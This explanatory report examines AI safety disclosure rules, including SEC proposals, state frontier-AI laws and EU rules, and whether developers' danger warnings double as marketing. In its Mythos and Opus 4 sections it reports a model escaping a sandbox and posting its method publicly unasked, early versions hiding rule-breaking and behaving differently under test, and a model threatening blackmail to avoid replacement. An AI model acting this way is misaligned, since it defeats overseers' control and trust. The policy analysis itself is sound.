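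The SEC's rule fared worst of the three. Three commissioners created it, and a later majority needed only to stop defending it. But undoing the European and Californian laws takes a new legislative vote or a court ruling. An AI safety rule that the SEC adopted on its own authority would have the same weakness.

### What the AI proposals would require

The Investor Advisory Committee adopted its recommendation by 14 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). The committee asked the SEC for guidance under which companies would define "artificial intelligence", disclose how their boards oversee AI, if they do, and report any material effects of AI. Companies would report separately on their internal operations and their consumer products. The committee's examples, listed by Crowell & Moring, include job cuts, cybersecurity risks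 and an airline's use of AI to set prices. Companies would get up to a year to prepare.

The proposal covers the use of AI across the whole economy and contains little about dangerous models. A developer could probably comply without disclosing its safety test results. The proposal also relies heavily on guidance, which can explain existing duties but cannot create new ones, so the SEC would probably have to adopt a rule to make every company define AI or describe its board's oversight. By law, the SEC must respond publicly to the committee's recommendations, but it does not have to follow them.

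The commissioners who spoke at the meeting were unenthusiastic. Peirce asked why it was a problem for companies to describe AI differently. Uyeda doubted that companies could separate the effects of AI from those of their ordinary business. The securities-law blog freewritings.law argued that hardly any company would admit to needing no board oversight of AI, so asking about it would produce generic answers. These are good objections to a rule for banks, airlines and retailers, which use AI in different ways. They are weaker against a rule for the few companies that train frontier models, because these sell similar products with similar dangers.

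Strauss and colleagues proposed something closer to a safety rule. They want companies to report AI incidents on Form 8-K and to include a permanent section on AI strategy, governance, risk and dependencies in the annual report. They modelled this on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule. They also want Congress to reverse the 2012 changes that let large private companies avoid public reporting. Otherwise, a developer could escape an SEC safety rule by staying private. But their rules would focus on material impacts rather than abstract capabilities, so they might not cover a test showing that a model could help make a weapon if nobody had yet used it that way.

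The newest proposal comes from the Long-Term Stock Exchange, founded by the entrepreneur Eric Ries, which has filed AI safety standards with the SEC. According to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026), published on 1 December, the standards would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, along with public reporting. The advisory committee's recommendation lacks this outside check.

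An exchange can set disclosure standards only for companies that list their shares on it, so the proposal would not bind a developer that listed only on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange. Few companies have chosen the Long-Term Stock Exchange. Two software companies, Asana and Twilio, listed there in 2021 but kept their New York listings. The standards might appeal to a developer that wanted to show investors it was careful, but a careless one could avoid the exchange.

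The standards also need the SEC's approval. The SEC (2019) published the exchange's original listing standards for comment before deciding whether to approve them. It must approve an exchange's rule if it finds the rule consistent with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and the process can take about eight months from publication. A court could still overturn the approval. In Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. SEC (2024), a federal appeals court overturned the SEC's approval of a Nasdaq rule that made listed companies disclose the race, gender and sexual orientation of their directors. The court thought the rule had too little to do with the purposes of the Act, such as preventing fraud and manipulation. Supporters of the AI standards would have to show that the safety of a company's models has more to do with those purposes, which should be easier if unsafe models can cause its share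 price to fall sharply.

Atkins's SEC might still like the idea of an exchange with optional, stricter standards. In its proposal to repeal the climate rule, the agency said that companies often volunteer extra information to attract particular investors, and that it expected this to continue. The exchange, LTSE, also petitioned for the SEC's plan to let companies stop reporting quarterly, so it is not a general advocate of more reporting.

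### What a safety item could contain

None of these proposals spells out what a frontier developer should report about safety. The four climate headings supply a rough outline.

| Climate heading | What an AI developer could report |
|---|---|
| Governance | Who can delay or withdraw a model on safety grounds, and whether anyone did so during the year |
| Strategy | How much revenue depends on models that the company would have to restrict if their main safeguards failed |
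| Risk management | Which tests for dangerous abilities the company ran before each release, who ran them and what result would have stopped the release |
| Metrics and targets | How many times a model acted outside its authorised limits, how serious each incident was and how the company found out |

Each entry requires a company to state a fact, so the item would avoid the most serious part of the compelled-speech problem. The revenue entry is the most conventional, because investors in a drug company already want to know how much it depends on one medicine. The entry on tests could be the most revealing, since a company that had never decided what result would stop a release would have to say so.

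### AI danger has no agreed unit

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it. Scientists can express methane and other gases in the same unit, and companies have had a common method for counting emissions, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, since 2001. An investor can therefore compare the emissions of two airlines. AI risks have no similar unit or method, and no formula combines the risk that a model helps someone make a virus with the risk that it breaks into a bank.

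Counting incidents avoids the need for a formula but has other problems. If an agent tries 300 passwords during one task, the company could count one incident or 300. A company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and will appear more dangerous. If investors punish high counts, companies will have a reason to monitor less. Heavily used models will also produce more incidents. Workplace-safety statistics handle a similar problem by counting injuries per 200,000 hours worked, and developers could report incidents per million hours of agent activity, though this rate would still omit incidents nobody noticed.

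Outsiders also have trouble checking the claims. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the opacity of AI development makes it "difficult or impossible" to judge whether the safety measures that developers report reduce the main risks. It recommends that companies better document how they manage risk. Independent examiners would help too, but they need a standard to check against, as emissions auditors have in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Without an equivalent for AI, an examiner could confirm that a developer had followed its own policy but would struggle to judge whether the policy was any good.

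The objection is weaker than it looks, because emissions mainly measure a company's effect on others and are a poor measure of an investor's climate risk. A software company with tiny emissions may have its only data centre on a flood plain, while a heavy emitter may face no carbon tax and no danger from storms. Much of the SEC's climate rule, including the parts on oversight and risk management, required descriptions that had no common unit. The cybersecurity rule has no unit of danger either. Since 2010, US law has also required mining companies to report safety violations and deaths in their SEC filings, though there is no unit for how dangerous a mine is.

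A disclosure rule could still include a safety item without a common unit, but for now the disclosures could not be used to rank developers by a single number. This is a loss for the rule's supporters, whose main argument was that it would allow comparison. They could still ask regulators to define an "incident" and a scale of severity, but regulators would need to revise those definitions often, and the first few years of figures would mostly reflect differences in how companies count.

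### Annual reports are too slow

A power company's emissions change gradually as it opens and closes plants, so a yearly figure describes them fairly well. A frontier developer may replace its main model several times a year, so a safety section written in February could be out of date by autumn. A yearly outside examination would have the same problem unless the examiner also looked at new releases.

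Part of the answer could come from the cybersecurity rule, which requires a company to report a cyberattack on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that the attack was material. Strauss and colleagues would extend this approach to AI incidents. A safety rule could also require a short report whenever a developer releases a substantially more capable model.

The difficulty is deciding which incidents companies must disclose. Suppose an agent escapes from a test environment, reaches the internet and then stops by itself without damaging anything. The incident might cost the company almost nothing, so its lawyers could reasonably decide it was immaterial. Yet it might be the best warning anyone gets of a much worse failure. A useful rule would therefore base its threshold on what the model did as well as how much money the company lost.

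The SEC is moving the other way. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, Atkins discussed commenters' suggestion that companies be allowed to omit immaterial information even when a specific item requires it. If the SEC adopted that suggestion across Regulation S-K, a developer could leave harmless escapes out of its reports even if a safety item required them.

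### Details that help attackers and rivals

A detailed AI safety report can carry a security risk that a factory's emissions report does not. It might show which kinds of request get past a model's filters, or how an agent got out of its test environment, and criminals could use that information before the developer had fixed the problem.

The cybersecurity rule offers a precedent here too. Companies do not have to publish technical details that would hinder their response to an attack, and the US attorney general can delay a report that would endanger national security or public safety. An AI item could likewise require companies to disclose the type of incident, its severity and whether they had fixed the cause, while an independent examiner reviewed the rest in private. Investors would then have to trust an examiner paid by the developer, as they already do with financial auditors.

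A lesser problem is that the reports could help competitors. Test results can reveal how capable a model is and sometimes how its developer trained it, and private or foreign competitors could read the reports without publishing their own. But developers already publish much of this information in system cards, and a count of incidents would do little to help a rival build a better model. The concern is more serious for unpublished test methods and for results on unreleased models.

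### Whether the SEC has the authority

The SEC's argument for repealing the climate rule would also make an AI safety rule hard to adopt. The agency now says that Congress let it add only disclosures similar to those already in the securities laws, which deal with a company's business, finances and management. The chief practical argument for an AI safety rule is that it would make disclosures consistent and comparable, but the SEC says that this is not in itself a legal basis for a rule.

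Some of the SEC's other criticisms would apply less to frontier developers. It complained that the climate rule covered virtually all listed companies, many of which had no business reason to track their emissions. Limiting disclosure to material emissions did not save them much work, because they had to measure their emissions to tell whether they were material. Frontier developers already test their models and record many of the failures, so reporting should cost them less. The SEC also acknowledged that it has sometimes required disclosures tailored to a particular industry's risks. A disclosure item that applied only to companies training the most capable models, and covered the product they sell, would be easier to defend on those grounds than a rule requiring climate disclosures from nearly all listed companies.

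The current SEC commissioners are unlikely to try to write an AI safety disclosure rule. Congress could settle whether the SEC has the authority by ordering the agency to write one, as Congress did when it made mining companies report their safety records.

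## The case for disclosure to the public rather than to investors

Even if Congress ordered the SEC to write a safety rule, the rule's purpose would be to protect people who buy shares. Suppose swindlers use a developer's model to cheat pensioners out of $2 billion through thousands of small crimes. Nobody can trace most of the crimes to the model, and no customer leaves because of them. The fraud costs the developer almost nothing, so even a complete and honest prospectus could leave it out.

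People who want disclosure to the public point out that a prospectus counts harm to people other than the company and its shareholders only as a possible cost to the company. Defenders of existing law can answer that anyone may read a prospectus, and that very large harms usually reach the company as lawsuits or new regulation. That is often true, but limited liability caps what shareholders can lose, so the company's losses need not grow in proportion to the damage. Investors also want to know whether the company would survive an accident, while outsiders such as hospitals need to know what sort of accident to prepare for.

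### A second prospectus

Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, proposed on 30 October 2026 that Anthropic file a "Public Risk Statement" as well as its prospectus. The prospectus's risk section takes up about 30% of the 240,000-word filing and covers catastrophe, job losses, rogue agents and the concentration of power in the industry. Chakravorti doesn't accuse the company of hiding dangers, but he objects that the filing presents these harms only as things that might cost Anthropic money. The company also lists its public statements about AI risks as a hazard, warning that they "may be used against us in litigation".

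He measures disclosure against the Register of AI Risks & Remedies, which he compiled with the charity Oxfam. Its 103 entries come from investigations, court proceedings, media and technical reports. It ranks risks by severity and covers who bore the consequences and whether remedies are ready. The entries show a pattern of people relying too much on AI and losing the skills they need to supervise it. Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance once, in passing, and doesn't mention deskilling, though it does acknowledge that human oversight can fail under pressure to raise productivity. A Public Risk Statement would have to identify the people responsible for checking the AI's work and report whether they can really overrule it, given their powers, their workload and the records they can see.

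Chakravorti's examples show how hard it would be to define what such a statement should contain. He mentions a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills eroded, and a Kenyan worker who had to label toxic content. None of these harms came from Anthropic's models. Dutch authorities ran the fraud system, the Polish doctors used software that spots growths during colonoscopies, and the Kenyan workers labelled text for OpenAI. Anthropic could truthfully omit all of them from a statement about its own products. To cover such cases, a rule would have to specify how much a developer must report about what its customers do with a model, or a public body would have to keep the register itself.

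He also argues that shareholders may eventually bear costs that first fall on outsiders. That might persuade investors to support a second document, but it weakens the case for one, because the prospectus should already disclose a material cost that is likely to reach the company. The proposal is most useful for harms that may never affect the company, such as the pensioners' losses.

### What a public benefit corporation reports

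Chakravorti bases his proposal on Anthropic's status as a Delaware public benefit corporation. In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery confirmed in Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park that directors of such a company, unlike directors of an ordinary corporation, must not focus solely on stockholders' wealth.

Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to give its stockholders a statement, at least once every two years, on how it has promoted its stated public benefit and the interests of "those materially affected by the corporation's conduct". The board must describe its objectives, its standards for measuring progress, the facts about the company's performance against them, and its assessment of the result. The people affected have no right to receive the statement unless the company's charter or bylaws make it public. Anthropic does publish a public benefit report, but Chakravorti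 says the company's disclosures describe effort rather than results.

Outsiders cannot sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. In a listed company, that right belongs to shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares.

Experts interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) thought Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Its stated purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity, which is much harder to measure than profit. Its board could count the safety research the company published or the break-ins its models took part in, and the two counts would give very different impressions. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not ask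 the right questions about what counts as a public benefit.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the share that gives them their votes. They elect three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1% of those shareholders' votes. The trust helps nominate the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust cannot determine the directors' everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of them. The trust can act on the public's behalf to a limited extent, but it does not give the public a right to information.

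Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, credits Anthropic with writing rules for itself and explaining how it applies them, as when it held back its Mythos model. He thinks the weak point is the monitoring and reporting of failures. At Enron, Lehman Brothers and FTX, insiders knew of the trouble well before outsiders did, and he expects the temptation to suppress bad news to be stronger at a frontier AI developer. Enron and Lehman were listed companies with full disclosure duties, so their collapses are also a reason not to rely on such duties alone.

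Anthropic may not always know about its own failures. Gadinis points to warnings in the company's prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Because developers cannot report failures they haven't noticed, a useful disclosure law would also have to require them to look for failures.

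Gadinis expects the stock-market listing to bring out more information, partly because so many people will be asking questions. The public would benefit from the answers, though most of the questions will probably be about what affects the share price.

### State laws that require public disclosure

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to tell the public about catastrophic risk. California's and New York's laws expressly exclude a fall in share value, the loss that securities law exists to compensate, from the damage that counts. The European Union also regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, but most of the information its law requires goes to officials.

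| Law | Developers covered | What they publish | What goes only to officials | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties need revenue above $500 million | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Serious incidents, within 15 days; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
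| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | Same as California | Same as California, but incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, mostly from January 2027 | Same thresholds | Same as California, plus yearly audit results; framework and audits start in 2028 | Same as New York | Same as New York |
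| EU AI Act, since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; safety duties mainly above 10²⁵ operations | Summary of training data | Technical documentation, on request; serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*California SB 53*, reproduced by AGORA (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. The pensioners' losses would not qualify, because they come from many separate frauds committed by people. Most of the harms that Chakravorti wants companies to report, such as deskilling, would not qualify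 either.

A developer's framework must explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it protects the model from theft. The developer must follow its framework and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Amodei similarly says that Anthropic supported transparency laws early on because rules written in advance might miss the most important risks.

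The drawback is that a modest framework is easier to comply with. Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 is separate from its voluntary safety policy. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the voluntary policy may go beyond what regulation requires. A company that breaks a promise in its voluntary policy does not automatically violate SB 53, although it would if it made a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

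SB 53's ban on misleading statements might make companies say less. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* suggested that the safest course for a company is to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. This effect seems limited, since the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and large developers still have to publish their risk summaries. But interviews and essays are voluntary, so executives could become more guarded in them.

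### Incidents stay confidential

The state laws give the public little information about the failures that worry Gadinis. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the report is exempt from public-records requests. The public will get anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027. California's legislature reasoned that publishing the details could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident.

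The definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries from a model that is out of control or whose weights (the numbers that make it work) someone has stolen or tampered with. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. An agent that broke into another company and did $10 million of damage without deceiving its developer would probably not qualify. Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. Among other changes, they limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm and made assessments of internal use confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

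New York's law mostly follows California's. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred and, like California's law, exempts these reports from public-records law. Developers must pay for the office that supervises them, which is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the department may consider additional publication requirements, so New York could release more about incidents without a new law. The same article says legislators dropped a requirement for outside auditors that was in an earlier version of the bill.

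Illinois kept an audit requirement. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in AI safety every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. This addresses part of the monitoring problem, because someone outside the company can compare its public account with its records. But if the framework sets a low standard, the developer can pass the audit by meeting it.

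The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law because both require companies to disclose information and leave it to others, not the government, to judge whether what a company offers is good or bad. But someone who dislikes a published safety framework still has to live with the risk, whereas an investor who dislikes a prospectus can decline to buy the shares.

### Europe's rules

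The EU applies its main safety duties to models that pose "systemic risk". According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, it presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, pose this risk, and the European Commission may designate models below that line because of their abilities. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

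EU rules require AI companies to publish much less than they report to regulators. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, which is more useful to authors and musicians with copyright claims than to someone worried about a cyberattack. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, but they have to publish summaries of these only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

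The EU's fines are much larger than those in the US. The Commission has been able to impose them since August 2026, and a developer with €50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion. European officials may therefore learn a good deal under threat of such fines, while the public in California gets more documents, backed by weaker penalties.

### Federal auditors and AI that builds AI

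The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The commitments follow an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

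Two weeks before that accord, a coalition that included Common Cause and Consumer Reports told the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The coalition wanted compulsory, independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. The companies now have a December deadline, but an auditor's findings will help the public only if somebody publishes them.

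Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has also proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, October 2026). The proposal would let the federal government see more of the work done before a product exists. State laws require a public report only when a developer releases a model, so a company could hand much of its research to AI for months without telling the public. California's quarterly summaries cover catastrophic risks from internal use, but they are confidential and don't have to include how much of the research AI does.

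Information about how much of a company's AI research is automated would also matter to investors, because automation could cut costs and speed up new products. The public has a different reason to want it, because if AI systems design and test their successors, people at the company may understand the new models less well, and flaws could pass from one generation to the next. Without revealing its methods, a developer could report what share of its research AI carries out and which decisions still need human approval.

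### Enforcement without private lawsuits

Sceptics can object that disclosure to the public lacks the private lawsuits and personal liability that make securities law effective. Under the state AI laws, only an attorney general can collect the penalties, and the developer pays them rather than its executives. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits for violations, according to Wilson Sonsini. California's law has no express bar. Sceptics can also object that the penalties are small for a large developer, since one with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes.

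Legislators knew they were accepting weaker laws. After California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, several states put less emphasis on liability and more on transparency, partly because of the controversy over that bill, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). SB 53's maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

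People injured by a model can still sue under ordinary law, because the California and New York statutes leave other legal remedies intact. A victim could sue for negligence and use the developer's published framework as evidence of precautions it had promised to take. The victim would still have to prove that the model caused the injury, which the cheated pensioners could rarely do. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

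California also lets safety staff sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This right may encourage disclosure more than the fines do, since insiders usually know about a failure first. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Investors in listed developers may also be able to bring a securities suit over a false statement in a safety framework, although any damages would go to the investors, not to the people in danger.

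Private lawsuits would also have a drawback. Atkins blames fear of litigation for the long, defensive risk sections in annual reports, and if anyone could sue over a system card, lawyers might start writing system cards the same way. Larger public fines would avoid some of that. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports penalties that are tied to global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that a Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

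Fining a company, however heavily, does not make anyone personally answerable for what it publishes. Legislators could require the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify the company's safety framework, as securities law already requires them to do for each annual report.

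## The case that warnings of danger are also marketing

Some critics think AI developers gain from talking about the dangers of their products, because warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its power to customers and investors. People who propose compulsory disclosure assume instead that companies would rather keep quiet about such dangers. A warning can be true and still help sell something, as when a security firm shows a bank a real flaw in its website and then offers to fix it.

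### Four versions of the claim

The most common version of this argument is that warning about a product's dangers advertises its capabilities. An essay in Undark, a science magazine, argued that telling the public AI could end human existence is an effective way for AI scientists to show that their work matters, and concluded that "doomsaying is great marketing." In *Selling You The End Of The World*, the technology journalist Karl Bode complained in June 2026 that Anthropic wants people to think its software is far more capable than it is. The argument would be supported by evidence that companies stress the dangers that make a product look impressive and say less about its limits.

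Warnings might also make a company look trustworthy. Bode thinks alarming coverage helps Anthropic persuade people that it develops AI ethically, and some analysts think warnings also help with investors. Lim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears* that James Ooi of Tiger Brokers said the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus would help over the long term because they showed that managers understood the risks. Lim also reports that investors may demand a higher return for holding AI shares in the short term. These are opinions, and evidence that customers or shareholders chose the company because of its warnings would be stronger.

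Others suspect that developers want rules that burden their rivals. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, said in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with free, open models. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an article in his newsletter The Batch, later discussed the incentives for doomsaying. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear for "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to suit the companies it governs.

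Anthropic supports transparency laws, but the main duties in the state laws fall only on large developers, so they burden Anthropic but not start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, a California bill that was vetoed, which would be odd if they wanted regulation to hold back their competitors. That accusation would be more plausible against a proposal to restrict models that anyone can download, since this would hurt rivals with a different business model.

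The last version of the argument is that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from present harms. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American that AI companies' research reports misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks, a different strategy from the tobacco industry's. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the scientific findings against smoking by calling for more research.

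The state laws' narrow focus on catastrophic risk gives this argument some support. But legislators may have had their own reasons for starting with catastrophes. Also, Anthropic's best-known product warning, about a model called Claude Mythos Preview, concerned flaws in software that people were already using.

### The decision to withhold Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic said it would not make Mythos generally available because the model was too good at breaking into computers. Instead, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

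The announcement is a warning, but it also reads like a product launch. According to Anthropic, Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system famous for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. The company also said Mythos scored higher than any other model on a variety of coding tasks. It offered participants up to $100 million in free usage and listed the price they would pay afterwards.

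The same day, the company published Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which is more than 240 pages long. The two documents differ in several places.

| Subject | Announcement | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at attacking software | Thousands of flaws found, with three examples | Similar successes, but also failures against a simulated industrial network and a well-configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated computer) |
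| The model's own misbehaviour | Only a link to the system card | A few dozen significant incidents inside Anthropic, nearly all with earlier versions |
| Overall danger | The fallout if such abilities spread "could be severe" | Catastrophic risks "remain low" |
| Reason for withholding the model | Safeguards against its most dangerous outputs are not ready | Largely its cyber skills; Anthropic's own safety policy did not require it |

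In one incident, a tester told an early version of Mythos to try to escape from a sandbox and message the researcher in charge. It escaped and emailed the researcher, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic called the final model its best-aligned yet, meaning that it came closest to behaving as intended. The company also thought Mythos probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released, since people give a more capable model harder jobs and watch it less closely.

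Leaving the failed attacks out of the announcement made the model look more formidable, as the capability version predicts. The omission of the escape is harder to explain, because it was a more dramatic story than an old flaw in OpenBSD. One possible reason is that dangerous software flaws give companies a reason to want Mythos, which can help find them, but companies may hesitate to use a model that sometimes hides its mistakes.

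Still, Anthropic published the card at once, linked to it from the announcement and urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do lasting harm. Customers could learn about both dangers on the same day. The two documents differ in emphasis mostly because they have different purposes, so the difference does not amount to selective framing.

### Was it a publicity stunt?

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in Ng's newsletter, said Anthropic's caution might be justified but also had "elements of a publicity stunt." The article compared Mythos to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI promoted in 2019 while withholding it as too dangerous. More powerful successors later went on sale to the public, and society adjusted to them.

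The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the comparison between GPT-2 and Mythos in *Claude Mythos*. He argued that OpenAI had a general worry about what GPT-2 might do, while Anthropic knew that Mythos would give attackers unknown flaws in nearly all important software. He added that Anthropic could in theory have used those flaws itself. Its restraint is weak evidence of sincerity, because most companies do not commit computer crimes. The specificity of Anthropic's claims is better evidence. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets it prove later what it had found without revealing the details to attackers.

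Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. If that count is roughly right, Anthropic did not invent the danger. But the figure would also be good advertising, so it is weak evidence of why the company chose to publicise the danger.

Two weeks before the launch, Anthropic accidentally leaked a draft announcement, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee. The draft described Mythos as a "step change" in performance and a serious danger. Anthropic had evidently planned to present the capability and the danger together, which a company might do because it was worried or because it wanted to boast.

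Defenders also point out that withholding a model costs revenue. Limiting access to Mythos must have cost Anthropic something, but less than a full withdrawal would have. Selected customers could use the model, and Anthropic wrote in a separate risk report that its own staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. On 2 June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations. That month it also released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with safeguards for the general public. The sacrifice therefore lasted less than three months, and the model received a great deal of press coverage in the meantime. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company lost or gained money overall.

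### Launches that played down danger

Developers often don't open their launches with warnings of danger, which suggests that danger doesn't reliably sell models. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it promoted the model as the world's best at coding and mentioned stricter safeguards only briefly. The finding that made headlines was in the system card. In a fictional scenario, engineers planned to replace the model, and the model had emails suggesting that one of them was having an affair. It threatened to expose him in 84% of runs of one version of the scenario. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use, but Anthropic could easily have opened the announcement with that figure if it had wanted to frighten people.

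Other developers published safety information late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card, its shorter equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. These cases look more like ordinary corporate reticence than doomsaying.

Fable 5's launch is harder to classify. Anthropic made the model perform worse on some requests related to building highly capable AI without telling the affected users, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile". After protests, Anthropic changed the model to refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model, and to tell the user which it has done. A company that cared only about looking trustworthy would be unlikely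 to degrade its product secretly. But the restriction also made Fable less useful to anyone building a competitor, so it is not clear evidence of a safety motive either.

### How developers choose their benchmarks

Companies mostly advertise capability through benchmarks, which are standard tests that give a model a score. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the launch announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one model release. The most popular benchmark, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

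Developers also disagreed about what the tests measured. Only 53.7% of announcements that cited LiveCodeBench, a programming test, presented it as a test of coding. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, first presented it that way but later listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices" to tell a story of progress, and that they put market position ahead of scientific comparison.

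Some of the variety has an innocent explanation. Models quickly master old tests, so developers need new ones, and a benchmark published in November can't appear in many announcements by December. The study also left out model cards, where developers may report scores that they do not advertise. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates why a missing score is hard to interpret. Two Indian models had no published result on a well-known science test, and the public record did not show whether their developers had skipped the test or run it without publishing the result.

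Other cases look more deliberate. Meta and OpenAI launched flagship models on the same day in 2026 and highlighted different tests of professional work, according to *JobBench rankings provided by Radha Poovendran*, a post by ACTION, a research institute whose members helped build both tests. Meta chose JobBench, which its model topped, and OpenAI chose Agents' Last Exam, on which its model set a record. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, admitted the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks. The paper also says OpenAI promoted its o3 model with a score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test whose creation it had secretly funded.

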